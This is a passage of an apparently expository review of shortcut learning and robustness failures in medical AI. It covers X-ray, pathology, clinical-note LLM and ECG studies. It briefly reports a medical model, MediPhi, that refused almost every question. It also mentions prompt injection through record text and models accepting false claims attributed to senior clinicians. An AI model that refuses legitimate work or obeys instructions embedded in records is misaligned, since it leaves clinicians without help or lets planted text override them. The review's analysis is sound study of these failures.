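| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' data had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set. But on Mount Sinai's patients alone, its AUC was only 0.003 higher than that of a network trained only on Mount Sinai's data, and on NIH's patients it was 0.017 lower than that of a network trained only on NIH's data. Almost all of the improvement on the pooled data must have come from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's.

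The network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, so the additional data may also have helped it recognize pneumonia. But with only 39 pneumonia images from Indiana, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885, which is too wide to be sure.

In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues drew several sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 on pooled patients and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are again imprecise, but the only plausible explanation for the large rise on pooled patients is that the model used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

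Removing an obvious marker from the images wouldn't have solved the problem. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. It relied heavily on the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark left or right. But when an NIH image was divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

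Training at a single hospital does not remove the risk either. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used different makes of portable scanner, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by eye. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so a network could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

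Part of the difference between the hospitals came from how their images were labelled, not from disease. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility. A network that recognised Mount Sinai's images was therefore also predicting labels based on a broader definition of pneumonia.

Early COVID-19 research came close to the extreme case where a is 1 and b is 0. Many groups took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their comparison images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical dataset from 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 older X-rays from NIH. Networks trained on it did very well on held-out images from the same sources but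 lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

Simpler networks had the same problem. The original networks still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so it is unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see. Networks trained on the Spanish images also performed much worse on the original dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images all came from the Valencia region.

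DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without to check what the networks used. The new marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million. Only about four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. These tests used individual images, so they show that the networks could rely on such cues but not how often they did.

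A developer can crop out a marker, but contrast and sharpness affect every pixel, including those that show the disease. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues trained networks to detect artificial changes in contrast or sharpness in normal chest X-rays. Without being trained on any disease, these networks separated the COVID-19 images from the others in a popular public dataset, COVIDx, with AUROCs of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. On three datasets that medical professionals had assembled, they scored between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

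The same study compared two diagnostic models. One, trained on COVIDx, scored 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside datasets. The other, trained on COVID-19 and non-COVID-19 patients from the same hospitals and the same months, scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside data. A hospital choosing between them based on the developers' own test results would have picked the model that did worse on outside data.

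External validation exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at the new hospital, and some cues work almost everywhere. The best-known example is the chest drain, which doctors use to treat pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images and found that 80% of the test images labelled as collapsed lung already showed a drain.

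The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. (If the researchers had compared both groups with the same patients without a collapsed lung, the overall figure would be the weighted average, about 0.91, so the comparison groups probably differed.) The patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. Like the doctor's "?pneumonia", a drain reflects a judgment that a clinician has already made. Drains accompany collapsed lungs at other hospitals too, so a network that relies on them could pass external validation and still miss new cases in an emergency department.

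### Tissue slides and the robustness index

The X-ray studies mostly used networks trained for a particular diagnosis. Much current work starts from foundation models instead. The most detailed measurements of shortcuts in these models come from pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. Laboratories stain tissue with slightly different chemicals and scan the slides on different machines, so the same tumour can look pinker in one hospital and bluer in another.

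A pathology foundation model turns each tile, a small square of a slide, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the tile. For each medical task, developers then train a small classifier on these embeddings. Tiles with similar embeddings are called "neighbours", and a classifier tends to give neighbours the same diagnosis. If tiles are neighbours because they come from the same hospital rather than because they show the same tissue, the diagnosis can depend on the hospital.

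*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) introduced a robustness index to measure this. For each tile, they counted how many of the 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type and how many shared its medical centre. They then summed each count over all tiles and divided the first total by the second. A value above 1 means that cancer type influences the neighbourhoods more than the centre does.

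They tested ten models on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor, Phikon, at 0.84. A simple classifier given Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre correctly 99% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 named the wrong cancer, it had also usually matched the patient's tissue to tissue from the same centre with a different cancer. The closest tiles responsible for the error came from the patient's own centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

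PathoROB, a later public benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, covers 28 types of tissue from 34 centres. It uses a stricter version of the index that ignores neighbours which match the tile in both respects or in neither, because they can't show which influence is stronger. It counts only neighbours with the same tissue from another centre (SO, for same and other) and neighbours with other tissue from the same centre (OS):

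robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

Suppose 25 of a tile's 50 neighbours match it in both tissue and centre, 5 match only in tissue, 15 match only in centre, and 5 match in neither. The original index divides the number that match in tissue by the number that match in centre, which gives (25 + 5)/(25 + 15) = 0.75. The PathoROB index counts only the neighbours that match in exactly one of the two, and gives the fraction of those that match in tissue, 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25. Tissue and centre have equal influence when the original index is 1 or when the PathoROB index, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.5. A score of 0.8 is therefore fairly good on the PathoROB scale but poor on the original one.

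According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found PathoROB scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 models, and models trained on more data tended to score higher. They also tried to correct the problem without changing the models, by recolouring the slides to a common standard and statistically removing differences between centres from the embeddings. Even together, these corrections didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

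An average score can also hide tiles on which a model is much worse. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that the PathoROB index skips any tile that has no SO or OS neighbours nearby. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles with and without breast cancer, the index used only 10% to 46% of the tiles, and the share depended on the model. Their alternative gives every tile its own margin:

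margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same tissue from another centre, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of other tissue from the same centre. A positive margin means that tissue influences the distances more than the centre does. The best median on Camelyon was 0.20, which means that d_OS was 1.5 times d_SO for a typical tile.

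All 20 pathology models had tiles on which the centre was the stronger influence. The share was 9% of tiles for GenBio-PathFM, 13% for Virchow2 and 99% for Hibou-L. On each of the three tile benchmarks, every model's average margin was negative for the worst tenth of tiles.

Ordinary accuracy scores barely reflected these differences. For all 20 models, simple classifiers told cancer from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy, including 97% for Hibou-L. When most of a tile's neighbours share both its tissue type and its medical centre, a model can give the right answer without having separated tissue type from centre.

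The margin did predict how much accuracy models lost when the researchers deliberately created a shortcut. They trained classifiers on data in which they linked the centre more and more closely to the diagnosis, and foundation models with lower margins lost more accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the three benchmarks (1 would be a perfect match in order). It was weaker, between 0.64 and 0.85, at centres that had supplied no training data, since new centres also differ in other ways.

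Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, a model trained on everyday photographs, for comparison. Its median margin on Camelyon was higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was the least accurate at recognising cancer. Training on pathology slides evidently helps a model recognise tissue, but often helps it recognise the laboratory even more.

### How far the repairs work

The most promising repair is to change the foundation model itself. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten models further, without diagnostic labels, to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. Every model improved, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. On Camelyon, whose five centres were not used in the fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.02 to 0.70. Its embeddings had clustered by centre, with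 no relation to cancer, but after fine-tuning they clustered largely by cancer and had almost no relation to centre.

The fine-tuning seems to have removed little or no signal about the disease when it removed the traces of the hospital. Across 63 tasks on whole slides, such as grading tumours and predicting mutations, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. That gain is small compared with the change in the index, and a few models did slightly worse on other benchmarks. Most of the researchers work for Waiv, the company that developed the method, so an independent replication would be useful.

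*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports that every model improved on the PathoROB index, by 0.048 to 0.366, with scores tending to converge near 0.9. On one dataset, however, neighbouring tiles became slightly less likely to show the same tissue.

The index measures which tiles a model represents as similar, not how accurately it diagnoses disease. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly show how well a model will predict outcomes such as survival at a new hospital. It also pools tiles into one score, so a rise to 0.87 doesn't show whether the worst tenth of tiles improved as much as the rest.

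Both methods target only stains and scanners, so they wouldn't help with a chest drain, which is really in the patient, or with a hospital that applies the pneumonia label more readily. For those problems, the evidence favours changing the training data. The COVID-19 model trained on patients from the same hospitals and months kept its accuracy elsewhere, and Zech's pneumonia model had no significant drop in Indiana once both hospitals had the same share of cases. But balancing the data works only for cues that somebody has thought of, and it requires enough cases of every combination of cue and disease. To balance chest drains, a developer needs many X-rays of collapsed lungs before treatment, and these are in short supply.

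### Race, sex and age

Networks can also infer a patient's race, sex and age from medical images. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can identify race from images in which clinicians can't see it. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise sex well from chest X-rays taken at new hospitals, but lost much of their ability to recognise COVID-19. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex at both the original and the new hospitals, a network could use sex as a cue and still do well in external validation.

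Concluding from such findings that a model discriminates, as people often do, requires separate evidence for each of three claims: the model encodes the attribute, it uses the attribute to make the diagnosis, and patients are worse off as a result.

Encoding means that the embedding reveals the attribute. With E for the embedding, A for the attribute and Y for the diagnosis, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, write the condition as

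I(E; A | Y) > 0.

This means the embedding still contains some information about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis matters because heart failure, for example, is more common in old age, so any embedding that captures heart failure will also contain a little information about age.

Cajas and colleagues applied 13 detection methods to the embeddings of chest X-rays from two American collections. On the first collection, 6 to 8 methods gave positive results for sex, depending on the model, and 6 or 7 did for age and race. But three of the 13 methods also gave positive results every time on artificial data that contained no such signal. Of the other 10 methods, 3 to 5 gave positive results for sex on the first collection and 2 or 3 on the second. For age and race, 3 or 4 did on the first collection and 2 on the second.

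This preprint provides only modest evidence that these models encode patient attributes. It doesn't contradict the earlier work on race, because a network trained specifically to find an attribute can pick up a signal that general-purpose detectors miss.

A model can encode an attribute without relying on it. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from Virchow2's embeddings with 96% accuracy, yet the tissue still influenced the embeddings of most tiles more than the hospital did. To show that a model relies on an attribute, researchers have to change only that attribute and see whether the diagnosis changes. DeGrave and colleagues could do this with a marker, but nobody can change a patient's sex in an X-ray as cleanly.

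Researchers therefore often compare accuracy between groups, but these comparisons can mislead. Earlier studies had found that models detected collapsed lung better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested whether chest drains, which treat collapsed lung, explained this gap, since men and women in the datasets differed in how often their X-rays showed one. The gap was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains, but not after the researchers balanced the data for drains, so most of it came from models using the drains as a shortcut.

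Detection rates can differ between patient groups even when a model treats identical cases identically. Suppose it detects 90% of large lung collapses and 60% of small ones, whoever the patient is. In a group where 80% of the collapses are large, it finds 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of them. In a group where only 40% are large, it finds 72%. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings and diagnoses in the test.

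Such a correction helps identify the cause of the gap, but the gap can still harm patients. In the invented example, the model still misses 28% of cases in one group and 16% in the other. The remedy is to get the model to detect small collapsed lungs better, since hiding the patient's group from it would change nothing. Whether patients are worse off also depends on how doctors use the output and how many cases they would have missed without it. All the image studies described here used stored images, so none measured harm to patients.

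It can also be reasonable to let models use some patient attributes. Age is a risk factor for many diseases, and CURB-65 explicitly gives a point for it. If a model infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and raises its estimate of the patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, it is using sound medical information. Removing everything related to age could also remove signs of disease that become more common with age.

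The case is much weaker for race. A link between race and a diagnosis in hospital records may reflect who could afford care, which hospital they attended or how readily doctors tested them, and any of these can differ between cities. Cajas and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that encoded demographic attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps in accuracy between groups, while models that encoded less of this information tended to do better at other institutions. These are correlations between models, so they don't prove that removing the information would close the gaps.

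Even for age, it matters how the information reaches the model. A doctor who knows that the patient is 71 has already taken age into account, and may count it twice if the model's score also reflects age without the doctor knowing, as with a copied suspicion. If age is a named input, a hospital can change the entry from 71 to 51 and run the model again to see how much the score moves, but it can't do this when the network infers age from the pixels.

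## How do the wording and mistakes of clinical notes change a model's answer?

A clinical note carries traces of the people who wrote it, much as an X-ray carries traces of the scanner and the hospital. They choose between "says" and "claims", put a question mark beside a diagnosis they doubt, copy paragraphs from earlier notes and sometimes get a fact wrong. A coded field leaves most of this out, but a language model given the note receives all of it.

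Suppose two doctors see the same patient and write:

- "No chest pain, stopped smoking 2019, allergic to penicillin."
- "Denies chest pain, claims to have stopped smoking 2019, ?allergic to penicillin, from old letter."

A clerk filling in a form from either sentence would probably make the same three entries: no chest pain, stopped smoking in 2019, allergic to penicillin. The clerk would enter even the doubtful allergy, because missing a real one could kill the patient.

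In the notation used earlier, φ(x₁) = φ(x₂), so f(φ(x₁)) = f(φ(x₂)), and any model that works only from the form must give the same answer for both notes. If a model takes the sentences themselves as input, f(x₁) and f(x₂) can differ, because the model splits each sentence into word fragments and converts them to numbers, any of which can affect the output.

Some of these differences should affect the model's answer. The question mark and "from old letter" show that nobody has confirmed the allergy, which matters to a doctor choosing an antibiotic. "Denies" and "claims" are harder to interpret, because many doctors write "denies" about every patient out of habit, while "claims" may mean that the doctor doesn't believe the patient. A good model would take account of real doubt and ignore habitual wording, but its training data isn't labeled to distinguish the two.

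Negation can be just as unclear. "No fever, cough or confusion" rules out all three symptoms, but "No fever, cough and confusion since Tuesday" probably rules out only the fever. Confusion adds one point to a patient's CURB-65 score, so the two readings give different scores. Someone filling in the CURB-65 form has to decide whether the patient is confused and can ask if the note is unclear, whereas a model given the raw note returns an answer without showing which meaning it reflects.

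### The same patient in different words

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether rewording a patient's story changes the advice that doctors and language models give. They started with 1,954 cases, including health questions from Reddit, messages from cancer patients and written cases from medical exams. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then rewrote them. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made patients' messages more emphatic ("colourful") or more hesitant ("uncertain"). The originals and rewrites together made 6,232 scenarios.

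The researchers asked three yes-or-no questions about each scenario: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Five language models gave 226,191 responses. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, gave 7,356 annotations on a subset of the scenarios. Three physicians judged each of these scenarios, and none saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority vote on the original version counted as the right answer for every version.

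| Who answered | Accuracy on original cases | Average change after rewriting, in cases where the physicians' majority stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points |

GPT-4o matched the physicians on the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when rewrites made the patient's tone more colourful. Qwen's fell by 15.9 points. The rewrites were meant to be mild, adding at most one or two words such as "really" or "very" to a sentence.

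Physicians' accuracy also fell with the colourful messages, from 88.1% to 83.1% on the Reddit posts and from 89.9% to 85.0% on the cancer patients' messages. Some of that drop would probably have appeared even if tone had no effect on physicians, because the researchers scored the two sets of cases differently. Each physician's own vote helped decide the right answer on the original cases, but answers on the rewritten cases were compared with other physicians' majority vote.

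A rewrite might also change the medical facts, so a different answer could be correct. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The last column of the table shows the results. The physicians' 0.8-point loss is small partly because of this selection. The models' losses are more informative because changed medical facts are less likely to explain them. GPT-4o's average loss of 3.6 points includes the gender rewrites, which affected it less. When GPT-4o judged whether the patient should come in, the hesitant tone alone lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 86.6%.

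MedGemma's answers changed least, but this consistency has little value because the model averaged only 74.2%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored between 83.8% and 85.5% on each question.

A hesitant tone could lead the models to recommend either more care or less. One patient with stomach pain had eaten "something somewhat spicy" for lunch. A rewrite made the whole message more tentative and changed this phrase to "something possibly spicy". All five models recommended tests only after the rewrite, while most of the physicians recommended none for either version. In another case, a cancer patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. After the rewrite mentioned "some difficulty" and asked if this was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models no longer recommended a visit or a test. Most of the physicians recommended both for each version.

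The second example is less clear-cut because "some difficulty" arguably describes a milder symptom. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes or no doesn't prove that two versions are medically equivalent.

On the gender rewrites, Qwen lost 10.4 points on average and DeepSeek 15.0, while physicians lost no more than 2.4 on any question. The researchers had excluded cases involving pregnancy, sex-specific organs and similar topics. Most differences in accuracy between male and female patients were not significant, except that MedGemma was consistently less accurate for women on whether they should come in. For the other models, the results are better evidence of instability than of bias against one sex.

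Losses of 10 or 15 points are surprisingly large for a change of pronouns, and the rewriting itself may have caused part of them. The benchmark has no control version in which GPT-4o rewrote the text without changing gender or tone. The results also come from older models, and the tone rewrites changed patients' messages rather than clinicians' notes. The results show that tone can affect a model's advice, but a doctor's tone could have a larger or smaller effect.

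*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study led by the same researcher, also varied the format. It used GPT-4 to turn written cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, and then to summarise the patient's answers. The 36 medical students who took part recommended more home care and fewer tests when they worked from the conversations or summaries. The four language models didn't change in this way. A hospital that tests only how summaries affect its model's answers could therefore miss an effect on its staff.

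The 2025 study also found the models more sensitive than people to gender and style, but its measure, the mutual information between answers before and after rewriting, depends on how much the answers vary as well as how stable they are. A model that recommends tests for 98 of 100 patients, and for the same 98 after the rewrite, is perfectly stable but scores only 0.14 bits because its answers hardly vary. A student who recommends tests for 50 of the patients and then reverses ten answers, five in each direction, scores 0.53 bits. The models in the study recommended tests almost always and home care almost never, which may explain part of their low scores, so the accuracy figures from 2026 are better evidence.

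### Words that reveal who the patient is

GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o when the text named the patient's social group. The preprint *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases. Each case had 33 versions with the same clinical facts, one without a label and 32 with different social or demographic labels. GPT-5 tended to treat several historically marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases, compared with 41% to 73% for GPT-4o with comparable groups.

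A hospital can delete such labels, but the rest of the note may still reveal the patient's group. Gourabathina and colleagues cite two 2022 papers on this problem. *Write it like you see it*, by Adam, Yang and colleagues, found detectable differences by race in clinical notes and linked them to different model recommendations. *Negative Patient Descriptors*, by Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, documents racial bias in the words clinicians use to describe patients. If doctors write "claims" more often about one group, a model trained on their notes can learn to treat that group differently even when the record has no field for race.

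### When the note is wrong

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) used 300 physician-checked simulated cases to test how models handle false information. Each case contained one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test, a physical sign or a disease. The researchers counted it as a hallucination when a model elaborated on that detail instead of questioning it.

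Without a warning, the six models went along with the detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, made no significant difference. That makes sense if going along with the detail was already the most likely response.

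In the later preprint, GPT-5 by default adopted or elaborated on the made-up detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o did. A cautionary prompt lowered this to 7.67%. GPT-5 may therefore have been able to recognise most of the false details, but often accepted them unless the prompt told it to be careful.

But a warning could also lower the rate by making a model question true statements as well as false ones. Suppose a hospital's notes contain 10,000 statements, of which 20 are false. A model that flags 90% of the false statements and 2% of the true ones will raise 18 correct alarms and about 200 wrong ones. Staff who must check about 11 wrong alarms for every correct one may soon stop checking.

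A fair test of a cautionary prompt therefore has to include notes without errors. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) uses the MEDEC dataset, in which each note is either correct or contains exactly one wrong sentence, so a model that flags every note misclassifies all the correct ones.

Omar's group then tested how models handle false statements in real hospital documents, and published the study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* (2026), two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of discharge notes. The researchers also used simulated cases and 140 examples of health misinformation from online forums. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from Mount Sinai, the hospital group behind the study, gives the example of a discharge note that advised patients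 with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Several models accepted this advice.

In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that the models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of tests with discharge notes but only 8.9% of tests with Reddit posts. The rate for the simulated cases was also low. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives almost the same figures and an overall rate of about 32%. Both reports give the number of models tested as 20, but Mount Sinai mentions nine.

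These rates come from prompts that explicitly asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated information. A doctor who asks for a summary or a diagnosis doesn't normally include that request, so models might accept more false statements in everyday use.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, said in a statement quoted by Reuters that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its accuracy does. The gap between the discharge notes (46.1%) and the Reddit posts (8.9%) is weak evidence for this, because the two sets contained different claims. Cold milk for an inflamed gullet sounds harmless, while the Reddit claims included putting garlic in the rectum. Models may also have seen many corrections of popular myths during training. If clinical language were the main cause, the rate for the simulated cases would probably be high too. A cleaner test would put the same claim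 in a discharge note and a Reddit post.

The evidence that authority matters is better, because the researchers varied the prompt while keeping the claim the same. Models accepted more false claims when the prompt attributed them to an experienced senior clinician or warned that ignoring them would have serious consequences. When the prompt said that many people supported the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average. The appeal to authority increased acceptance with discharge notes and simulated cases but made no material difference with forum posts.

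Trusting a clinician is often sensible, but it can also lead a model to harmful recommendations, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates. Almost every statement in a hospital record carries a clinician's authority, whether or not the clinician checked it.

The models also differed so much that a hospital can't use the 32% average to predict how its own model will behave. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (learned multipliers) accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

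A model with a perfect score on these tests would still miss a common kind of error. Medical knowledge is enough to recognise a made-up test or bad advice, but not to tell that a note wrongly lists a penicillin allergy or records surgery on the right knee instead of the left. A doctor with only the note couldn't tell either. Catching such an error requires comparing the note with another source, such as the patient, a pharmacy record or an X-ray.

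### When an error spreads from note to note

Copying can make one source look like several. Doctors often start today's note by copying yesterday's and editing it. Suppose an admission note wrongly records a penicillin allergy, and the next three daily notes copy it. On the fifth day, a pharmacist calls the family doctor and writes that the patient does not have the allergy.

On a form, the correction replaces the old entry, but the notes still contain four statements that support the allergy, along with the one that contradicts it. A model that reads all five has to work out that the four came from one mistake and that the fifth corrects it. If a doctor copies the fourth day's note on the sixth day, the error will also be the most recent entry, so trusting the latest note will fail too.

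Little direct evidence shows how often models repeat copied errors. The discharge-note study inserted one false recommendation into each note. It shows that models can accept an error from a record, but not whether they are more likely to do so when the error is repeated. Researchers could test this by placing the same false allergy in one, two or four notes while keeping the correction the same.

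Language models now also help write the notes, as AI scribes that draft them from the conversation between doctor and patient. A 2025 report by Tierney, Gayre and colleagues covers over 2.5 million uses in one year. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examines how such drafts affect the next language model that processes them, particularly when they are too long or state diagnoses too readily. If a scribe changes "?pneumonia" to "pneumonia" and the doctor signs the draft without noticing, the next model receives a firm diagnosis that no doctor made. Text in a record can also act as an instruction to the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* examines this weakness, known as prompt injection.

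## What goes wrong when models take in speech and heart recordings?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) varies with where a technician puts the electrodes and how the machine filters the signal, and a voice recording varies with the microphone and the room. A model that takes in the raw recording also takes in these effects, and it can treat a change in the recording as a change in the patient.

### From measured intervals to the whole waveform

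On an ECG, each heartbeat appears as a small bump when the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike when the main pumping chambers activate, and a broader wave when those chambers recover. Older software filters out drift and muscle noise, finds the spikes, measures heights and intervals, and applies rules to the measurements. For example, to detect a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, it compares the height of the segment after the spike with fixed thresholds, as *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes.

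The QT interval runs from the start of the spike to the end of the recovery wave. It gets shorter as the heart beats faster, so doctors correct it for heart rate, often with Bazett's formula:

QTc = QT / √RR,

where RR is the time between beats in seconds. If the QT interval is 400 ms and the beats are 0.64 s apart (94 a minute), the corrected interval is 400/√0.64 = 400/0.8 = 500 ms. Doctors generally treat a value that high as a warning of dangerous rhythms. Anyone with a ruler can check it. Most ECG machines print at 25 mm a second, so the two intervals measure 10 mm and 16 mm on paper.

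Measurements made by hand can also mislead. The recovery wave fades gradually, and a reader who ends it 1 mm earlier gets a QT interval of 360 ms and a corrected value of 450 ms. Software has the same difficulty. In *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, Altman (2026) studied a condition in which an extra electrical pathway in the heart can cause fast rhythms. The ECG machine measured narrower spikes in the cases his model missed, but a widely used open-source program measured wider ones. He could find this conflict because both programs reported the width in milliseconds.

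A network that receives the ECG waveform returns a probability without measurements such as the QT interval. Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, trained two networks on over a million ECGs. The better network at detecting long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder, reached an AUROC of 0.767. A doctor can still measure the QT interval, but a normal value wouldn't prove the network wrong, because some people with the disorder have a normal interval. Developers can also train a network to output measurements, as in *ECGXtract* (2025), which gives the doctor something to check.

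### The same heart can produce different traces

*Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions* (Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues, 2026) tests a commercial ECG machine with a built-in network. The network uses a recording of normal rhythm to estimate whether the patient has bouts of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, at other times. No reader can see this in the trace. The machine reports one of four risk levels.

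The researchers recorded 30 people with the electrodes in standard positions, and again with the chest electrodes one rib space higher or lower. The risk changed by two or more levels in 5 people with the higher position and 7 with the lower one. But it also changed that much in 4 people when the researchers repeated the standard recording about 15 minutes later. One volunteer went from the lowest level to the highest.

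The researchers conclude that moving the chest electrodes affects the result, but with only 30 people, the 5 or 7 large changes seen after moving them are hard to distinguish from the 4 that occurred without moving them. The evidence is stronger that results vary even when the electrodes aren't moved. In a separate group of 149 patients, 51% changed level between two recordings made within four minutes, although only 5% moved by two levels.

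The researchers ran 60 stored recordings through the software again and every result stayed the same, so the differences came from the recordings, not from randomness in the software. Some of the differences may reflect real changes in the heart, which never beats exactly the same way twice. Either way, a single ten-second recording can put a patient in the wrong risk group. Hamada and colleagues suggest combining several recordings.

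Electrode errors are common. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* (Karabayir and Akbilgic, 2025) cites a rate of up to 64% of cases. Older software doesn't reliably catch them. In *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, one hospital's ECG machines flagged none of the traces in which human readers agreed that electrodes were misplaced. *LVCG* (2026) reports that its ECG model lost little accuracy under simulated moderate shifts in electrode position, but a lot under extreme ones. It did not test recordings with real placement errors.

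Filtering can have a much larger effect. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues wrote a program that removes mains-electricity interference and slow drift, which an experienced reader would ignore, then rescales the voltages to match those in the training data. It raised the networks' AUROC from 0.828 to 0.995 on ECGs from a Canadian study of ageing, and from 0.813 to 0.988 on those from UK Biobank, a large British research collection.

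The study also reports a rise from 0.741 to 0.992 on ECGs from the hospital that supplied the training data. According to its methods section, the researchers only converted the voltages in those recordings to millivolts, so the rise may come from correcting the units rather than from removing noise. A person reading the trace would notice the wrong scale printed beside it, but a network receives only the numbers.

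Cleaning didn't remove every difference between sites. One network's AUROC for heart attacks and poor blood supply to the heart was 0.984 at the training hospital, 0.954 at outside hospitals and 0.867 on public datasets. Differences in how sites label their ECGs could explain part of this gap.

A model's ranking on clean recordings may not hold on noisy ones. A standard ECG has 12 leads, each a different view of the heart's electrical activity. *TRACE* (2026) tested several ECG models with added noise, with two leads missing, and with a slow drift like that caused by breathing. Only the drift changed the ranking of the models that the researchers had trained in the same way. They added the drift after the filter that would normally remove it, so the result shows what can happen if a hospital's software skips that filter.

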